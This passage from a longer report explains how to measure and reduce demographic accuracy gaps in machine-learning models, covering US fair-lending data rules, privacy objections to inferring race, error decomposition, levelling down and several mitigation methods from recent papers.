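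An organisation that wants to measure a demographic gap has a good case that it meets the first condition, because class gaps and discovered subgroups can't replace that measurement. The deletion requirement is more awkward, because nobody can use deleted labels to test the next version of the model. The ban on sharing also seems to make it difficult for outside auditors to work with the labels.

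In the United States, whether a lender may ask about demographics depends on the type of loan. For ordinary consumer credit such as car loans, a lender generally may not ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had to estimate race in its 2013 car-loan investigation. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, lists exceptions to this ban, including a "self-test" of the lender's own compliance.

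Mortgage lenders must collect data on ethnicity, race and sex. According to the NCRC, which campaigns to keep this requirement, Congress added race and sex to the mortgage disclosure law in 1989 in response to evidence of discrimination. Orrick's *CFPB receives rulemaking petition to remove Regulation C* (2026) reports that a nonprofit law firm asked the CFPB in January to abolish the requirement.

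In May 2026, a CFPB rule narrowed the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, a requirement they had not yet fully implemented. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the rule removed loan prices, reasons for denial and the finer categories of race and ethnicity from the required data. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

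A separate CFPB rule, issued in April 2026, gives lenders less reason to measure disparities. It states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without a legitimate business justification. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but a lender whose model unintentionally serves one group worse now faces less legal risk under the Act.

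The rule may not last. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a challenge on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Objections to collecting or inferring race and sex

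The main privacy objection is that someone could steal the labels or use them to discriminate. The petition against mortgage data collection argues that it exposes applicants to discrimination by government and private actors.

A trusted third party can hold the labels so that the people who make decisions never see them. A lender, for example, can send the third party a list of applicants showing whether the model was right about each one, and get back only the accuracy for each group. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* lists this among several privacy-preserving approaches, along with cryptographic methods that let two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Results for very small groups can still expose individuals, since 0% accuracy for a group of three reveals that the model was wrong about all three people.

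Another reply is that a lender who wants to discriminate can already guess race from names and addresses. Leaving the labels out doesn't remove that opportunity, and it makes the discrimination harder to detect.

Inferring demographic labels avoids asking people an intrusive question, but it is more intrusive in one respect. People can decline to answer a question or correct a wrong answer, but they may never learn that their race was inferred from their surname, and then they can't refuse or correct the inference.

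One objection to inferring labels is that nobody should assign a race or gender to a person based on a face or name. The label may contradict how people identify themselves, and a classifier with two genders has no correct answer for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. A common reply is that estimating totals is different from labelling individuals. The title of the 2026 paper on gender imputation, for example, calls gender prediction illegitimate but says that imputation can yield valid measurements. An auditor can use probabilities to calculate a weighted accuracy, then delete the probabilities without ever recording that a particular person is a woman.

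Perceived identity is the right variable for some audits. If loan officers treat applicants worse because their names sound foreign, the relevant groups depend on how applicants' names sound, regardless of how the applicants would identify themselves.

These replies don't help people who are missing from the categories, because no weighting can recover a group that the auditor never defined. Self-reporting also has this problem if the form offers too few choices. A lender that records only "Asian" can't tell whether its model fails Vietnamese applicants, and the 2026 rule on small-business loans removed the finer categories that could have shown this.

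## Explaining a gap and deciding how to reduce it

A hospital with demographic labels and enough test patients to rule out chance may still find that its model is less accurate for one group. How it should respond depends on the cause. Adding more scans from that group to the training data will help if there were too few, but not if the scans lack the information needed for a diagnosis.

### Misfit, too little data and noise

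Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

| Part | Which errors it covers | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible model would make with the recorded data | Recording more about each person |
| Misfit | Extra errors because this type of model can't represent the right pattern | A more flexible model |
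| Variance | Extra errors because the training sample was limited | More training data, especially from the badly served group |

We can define the last two by imagining that we train the same type of model on many samples of the same size and take a majority vote of their predictions for each person. Misfit is the error caused by the vote differing from the best possible prediction, and variance is the error caused by individual models differing from the vote. When the vote is wrong, a model that differs from it corrects the error, so that difference counts as negative variance. Statisticians call misfit "bias", which is confusing in a discussion of fairness.

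The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences:

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (misfit₁ − misfit₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

These differences can cancel. If group 1 has 6 points more noise and group 2 has 6 points more variance, the gap is zero. Collecting more data from group 2 would then create a gap of up to 6 points without making anyone worse off.

Learning curves show how much of a gap is due to too little data. A researcher trains the model on samples of increasing size, measures each group's error every time, and fits a curve of the form

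error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the floor that the error approaches. Suppose that both groups have α = 1 and β = 1/2, but the floor is 5% for the majority and 9% for the minority. With 10,000 training cases, the majority's error is 6%. The minority's error depends on how many cases the hospital collects:

| Minority training cases | Minority error | Accuracy gap |
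| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19% | 13 points |
| 400 | 14% | 8 points |
| 1,600 | 11.5% | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4 points |

A hospital with 400 minority cases could halve the gap, from 8 points to 4, by collecting 9,600 more. The remaining 4 points are the difference between the two groups' error floors, and collecting more similar data will not remove them.

The floor contains both misfit and noise, which can't be separated using the curve alone. Trying a more flexible model helps, because noise depends on the data and not on the model. If the minority's floor drops, part of it was misfit. If several very different models all have the same floor, noise is the more likely explanation, though an untried model may do better. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size, because the shrinking term dominates the curve.

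They tried this on the Adult income data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the difference in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that with unlimited data this difference would settle at about 4 percentage points, and the difference in false positive rates at about 8.

The estimates of noise were much less certain. One method compares each person with the most similar people in the data, on the reasoning that no model can be right about everyone if nearly identical people have different incomes. It estimated the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method estimated it at no more than 4% for men, which contradicts the first. All the methods gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so noise may well explain part of the model's lower accuracy for men, but how much is unknown.

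When noise seems to be the problem, the next step is to find the groups whose outcomes the data don't explain. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help. In a second experiment, they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, and error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital can use these differences to decide where to look for missing information or which patients to collect more data on.

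If noise differs between two groups, provably no model can close the gap using the same data without doing worse than the best possible model. A method that forces the gap to zero has to add misfit or variance for the group with less noise, so it makes avoidable mistakes about that group.

### Why the best possible model can be unequal

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even with the best possible model and a representative dataset, accuracy will usually differ between groups whose data differ.

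Under covariate shift, the recorded features (X) are distributed differently in the two groups, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. Suppose that blood pressure is the only feature:

| Blood pressure | Share who are ill | Best prediction | Accuracy | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | Healthy | 90% | 80% | 40% |
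| High | 70% | Ill | 70% | 20% | 60% |

The best possible model is 86% accurate for group 1 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70) and 78% accurate for group 2 (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70). The gap is 8 points, even though the model treats everyone with the same blood pressure alike. Making the model more accurate would require recording something besides blood pressure.

Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 50% of older ones are ill, that the hospital sees equal numbers of both, and that scans come in three kinds:

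| | Clear scan | Ambiguous scan | Abnormal scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Healthy patients | 75% | 20% | 5% |

Of all the patients with ambiguous scans, 39% are ill, so the best model that ignores age calls them healthy. But 60% of the older patients with ambiguous scans are ill, compared with 14% of the younger ones, so a model that uses age should treat them differently:

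| | Model ignores age | Model uses age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, younger patients | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, older patients | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 14 points | 9 points |
| Recall, younger patients | 60% | 60% |
| Recall, older patients | 60% | 90% |

The second model is more accurate for older patients and no worse for younger ones, and its accuracy gap is smaller. But it violates equalized odds, which the first model satisfies. It also raises false alarms for 25% of healthy older patients, compared with 5% for the first model, so whether it is better for older patients depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

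All of this assumes the test data represent the patients the hospital will treat. Suppose the frailest older patients can't travel for a scan, so only 10% of the older patients in the test set are ill. The model that ignores age would then appear to be 91.5% accurate for both groups, and the 14-point gap would disappear. Biased sampling can also create a gap. If the disease were equally common in both groups, but the hospital recruited one group at a heart clinic and the other at routine check-ups, the same model would look less accurate for the clinic's patients. Pfohl and colleagues stress that nobody can detect this kind of problem from the test data alone, without outside knowledge of how people came to be in the dataset.

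### Controlling for differences in the data

Pfohl and colleagues propose checking whether a particular difference in the data explains a group's results. For accuracy, the check goes like this:

1. Choose a control variable, which can be the features, the true label or the model's own score.
2. For each person in the test set, estimate the probability that someone with that value of the control variable belongs to the group in question.
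3. Calculate the model's accuracy on the whole test set, using those probabilities as weights. The weighted test set now has the same mix of the control variable as the group.
4. Subtract the result from the group's actual accuracy. A difference of about zero means that the control variable explains why the group's accuracy departs from everyone else's.

In the blood pressure example, weighting everyone to match group 2's blood pressure gives an accuracy of 78%, the same as group 2's, so blood pressure explains the gap.

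On simulated data, the method mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Controlling for the features removed the differences under covariate shift, and also when the features nearly determined a person's group. Controlling for the true label removed them only under label shift, and only if the model didn't use group membership.

They then predicted two outcomes from US census survey data and compared racial and ethnic groups. For predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, the features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race to the model helped only a little. For predicting whether someone had public health insurance, the features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features therefore seem to have different chances of public coverage depending on their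 group. A developer could add race to the model if the law allows it, or look for the unrecorded facts for which race is a proxy.

The main weakness of these controls is that a bad model can pass them. Suppose the hospital's model tosses a coin for everyone with high blood pressure. Its accuracy falls to 82% for group 1 and 66% for group 2, so the gap doubles to 16 points. Weighting everyone to match group 2 gives 66%, and the unexplained difference is still zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the controls to supplement ordinary subgroup results. A hospital would also want learning curves and a comparison with more flexible models before concluding that a gap was unavoidable.

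Explaining a gap doesn't excuse it. If group 2 has more high blood pressure because its members have had worse housing and medical care, the 8-point gap reflects an injustice that the hospital's model didn't cause. The hospital can't fix that injustice by adjusting the model, but it could offer those patients a better test.

### What a smaller gap can conceal

When a developer changes the model, the gap can shrink because accuracy rises for the worst-served group or because it falls for the best-served group. The second is called levelling down. The reduction in the gap equals the fall in the highest score plus the rise in the lowest, so anyone with the subgroup scores from before and after the change can check how much each contributed.

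The results that Gupta and colleagues published for their loss function, which penalises differences between groups, include one case of each. They tested it on the seven-group corpus of posts described earlier and on HateXplain, a dataset of posts about five groups. These are balanced accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| | HateXplain | Seven-group corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap with an ordinary loss | 10.96 points | 21.92 points |
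| Gap with the penalty | 5.19 points | 5.54 points |
| Fall in the best score | 4.29 points | 3.05 points |
| Rise in the worst score | 1.48 points | 13.33 points |
| Share of the reduction due to the worst score rising | 26% | 81% |
| Change in the average score | −0.07 points | +4.68 points |

On HateXplain, the gap halved mainly because the model got worse at recognising posts about Asian people. Accuracy also fell by 2.5 points on posts about Africans, and it rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points for the other three groups. On the seven-group corpus, accuracy rose by 14 points on posts about Native Americans and 10 on posts about Pacific Islanders, but fell by 3 on posts about Black people and 1.5 on posts about Middle Eastern people. The method was the same in both cases, but the ordinary model had probably left much more room for improvement on the second dataset, where the two groups with the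 lowest accuracy were also the rarest.

Penalizing the squared difference between two groups' errors can lead to levelling down. Suppose the errors are 0.2 and 0.5. The total error is 0.7 and the squared difference is 0.09, so the loss is 0.7 + 0.09λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Raising the better-served group's error to 0.3 changes the loss to 0.8 + 0.04λ, which is lower whenever λ is above 2, so training would favor the change. Reducing the 0.5 error would be better still, but that may be impossible if it is due to noise.

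### Three aims

A developer can aim to minimise the gap, to maximise worst-group accuracy, or to improve some groups on condition that no other group loses. These aims can favour three different models:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Replacement 1 | 78% | 78% | 0 points |
| Replacement 2 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Replacement 3 | 93% | 83% | 10 points |

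Minimising the gap selects replacement 1, which is worse for both groups than the current model. Maximising worst-group accuracy selects replacement 2. If no group may end up worse off, only replacement 3 is allowed.

Replacement 1 looks absurd, and philosophers have made the same complaint about equality in general, calling it the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find hard to believe. Egalitarians often reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one way and still much worse overall. That position is consistent, but it gives a hospital no reason to install replacement 1.

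Egalitarians have stronger arguments where one group's advantage harms another. If a hiring model recognises strong candidates more reliably in group 1, strong candidates from group 2 lose jobs to them, so reducing group 1's advantage helps group 2. A second argument concerns respect, since a public agency whose software works well for one ethnic group and badly for another treats the second as less important, even if nobody intended it. A third is that a strict limit on the gap gives the better-served group, which often has more influence, a reason to press for a fix. The first argument has little force in medicine, where one patient's correct diagnosis usually takes nothing away from anyone else. The other two have some force there, but hardly enough to justify missing more cancers.

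Maximising worst-group accuracy avoids the absurd result of choosing a model that is worse for every group. But it depends only on the worst group's accuracy, so it can lead to a 10-point loss for another group in return for a 1-point gain for the worst one. If noise limits the worst group's accuracy, training can also keep concentrating on cases that no model could get right.

The no-loss rule is the easiest to defend to the people affected, but it protects existing advantages. The seven-group corpus has about 22,000 posts about Black people and about 2,000 about Native Americans. A strict no-loss rule would reject the model trained with the penalty because it loses 3 points on the first group, despite gaining 14 on the second. Yet the first group's lead is probably due in part to having eleven times as many examples.

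Because each group has its own yes/no output in that case, a developer could run both models and use the better one for each group. The developer would have to make that choice on separate data, or luck would inflate the results. On the seven-group corpus, the lowest balanced accuracy would still be 78.3%, no group would do worse than under ordinary training, and the average would rise to 82.6%. The gap would be 8.6 points instead of 5.5, so someone who looked only at the gap would reject the combination, even though every group does at least as well with it as with either model alone.

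### Training for the worst group

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, describe a method that focuses on the worst-served groups during training. It needs demographic labels for the training data. The model learns from batches of 64 images, and for each batch the method works like this:

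1. Among the ill patients, find the demographic group with the lowest average predicted probability of illness. These are the patients the model is most likely to miss.
2. Among the healthy patients, find the group with the highest average probability. These are the likeliest false alarms.
3. Add a penalty if the lowest-scoring ill patients in the first group don't score above the highest-scoring healthy patients from any group. Add another if the highest-scoring healthy patients in the second group don't score below the lowest-scoring ill patients from any group.

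The penalties use smooth approximations of "highest" and "lowest" so that one odd image doesn't dominate. Each group, such as women or patients over 60, is defined by a single attribute, so the method doesn't need enough data for every combination of age, race and sex.

Kurian and colleagues measured disparity on a scale where 0 means equal true and false positive rates across groups. On 3,300 retinal images, the average disparity by age, race and sex fell from 0.354 to 0.226, compared with 0.323 for GroupDRO, which gives the worst group's errors more weight. On 82,282 chest X-rays, it fell from about 0.25 to 0.127, compared with 0.163 for GroupDRO. Overall AUC fell by less than 0.01 on both datasets.

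The method's penalties never favour a model simply for becoming worse for the best-served group, which is an advantage over penalising the gap. But the disparity scale uses ratios between the lowest and highest rates, so, like the accuracy gap, it can improve when the best-served group does worse and no group does better. For example, if the true positive rates are 90% and 72%, the ratio becomes 1 when the 90% falls to 72%. The small loss of AUC makes a large amount of levelling down unlikely, but showing that the worst-served patients gained would require each group's rates before and after the method was applied.

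### Avoiding harm without demographic labels

Cai and colleagues pursue the no-loss aim without using any demographic labels in training. Their method trains one classifier that sorts people into groups, and a separate prediction model for each group. It tries to satisfy two conditions:

- Each group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as a single model trained on everyone.
- Each group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model would be.

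Write R_k(h) for the error of model h on group k, h₀ for the single model and h_k for group k's own model. Training tries to maximise, averaged over the groups,

[R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + the average over all groups j of [R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k)]

The first bracket is how much the group gains from having its own model, and the second is how much worse off it would be with a typical group's model. Changing who belongs to a group also changes the data its model learns from, so the groups and their models have to be trained together. For this reason, the method uses a smoother version of the sum in practice.

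The method did well on five standard datasets. On Adult, its overall accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 81.3% for a single model and 80.7% for separate models by race. On a German credit dataset, it was 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for a single model and 65.9% for separate models by sex. The German dataset covers only 1,000 people, so splitting it by sex leaves each model with little training data.

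The no-harm conditions apply to the groups the method creates, not to demographic groups. Suppose each learned group is three-quarters men, and the separate models gain 6 points for men and lose 2 for women. Each learned group gains 4 points on average, so the first condition holds even though women are worse off in every group.

The learned groups can also correlate with demographic traits. Cai and colleagues removed the sensitive attributes from training data about criminal defendants, and the two learned groups still differed in race, sex and age. A lender using the method could therefore unintentionally apply different models to different races.

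### When every class improves

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* provides evidence that a gap can be narrowed without lowering any group's accuracy, at least when the groups are classes. Its method builds on the finding that a network's internal representations of images are more spread out for hard classes than for easy ones. During training, the method requires a larger margin for the spread-out classes, so the score for the right answer must exceed the next-highest score by more. It also pulls the representations of images in the same class closer together. The method needs class labels but no demographic labels.

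The 28.9-point class gap on CIFAR-10 mentioned at the start fell to 20.5 points, entirely because the worst class improved. Accuracy on cats, the worst class, rose from 62.5% to 71.6%, while accuracy on automobiles, the best class, rose from 91.4% to 92.1%, a change of less than one standard error. Accuracy on birds rose from 70.1% to 78.3%, and the other seven classes also improved.

These models learned from only a tenth of the usual training images because accuracy with the full set is close to its ceiling. With so little data, variance was probably a large part of the error, and a method that reduces variance can help every class at once. The gains were smaller on harder tasks with normal amounts of data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the hardest third of classes and by 0.4 points on the easiest third.

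The study also tested GroupDRO with classes in place of demographic groups. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by 0.5 points on the hardest third and 0.6 on the easiest, so the gap between them didn't shrink. None of these experiments compared groups of people.

### Adding a second condition

A researcher can build a check against levelling down into the definition of success. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, did this in an audit of medical-imaging models. They tested conventional classifiers and simulated quantum ones on photographs of skin lesions, grouped by skin type, and on chest X-rays, grouped by age. They measured gaps in AUC, and counted a bias-reducing method as acceptable only if

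- the AUC gap between the best and worst subgroups fell, and
- overall AUC fell by no more than 0.02.

Of the 24 combinations of classifier, method and dataset, 17 narrowed the gap, but three of those failed the second condition. One of the three had the smallest gap on the skin photographs, so it would have ranked as the fairest model in that experiment by the gap alone. It cut the gap from 0.159 to 0.011, but overall AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.695.

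The second condition isn't strict enough, because overall AUC can hold steady while one subgroup gets worse. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't calculate subgroup AUCs after applying the methods. Their most successful quantum model on the skin photographs may be an example. Its subgroup AUCs were 0.858, 0.671 and 0.900 before the methods were applied. Afterwards, the gap was 0.083 and overall AUC was 0.808. If no subgroup's AUC had fallen, all three would be at least 0.817 (0.900 − 0.083), which is higher than the overall figure. That is possible, since overall AUC also compares patients from different subgroups, but it seems more likely that the best-served subgroup's AUC fell.

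The same weakness appears on HateXplain, where the gap halved and balanced accuracy fell by only 0.07 points on average, but by 4.3 points for posts about Asian people. Someone using a similar rule based on the average would approve this change.

The limit of 0.02 is also smaller than the chance variation in the results. Franco and colleagues say they chose it to be no smaller than the variation between training runs, but they report standard deviations of about 0.03 for the X-rays and 0.05 for the skin photographs. One method failed on the X-rays because it lost 0.021, which is less than one standard deviation.

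A better rule would apply the limit to every subgroup separately, as Franco and colleagues recommend for future work. This takes a lot of test data. The glaucoma study had 76 Hispanic patients, so two more wrong diagnoses would lower that group's accuracy by 2.6 points and exceed a 2-point limit.
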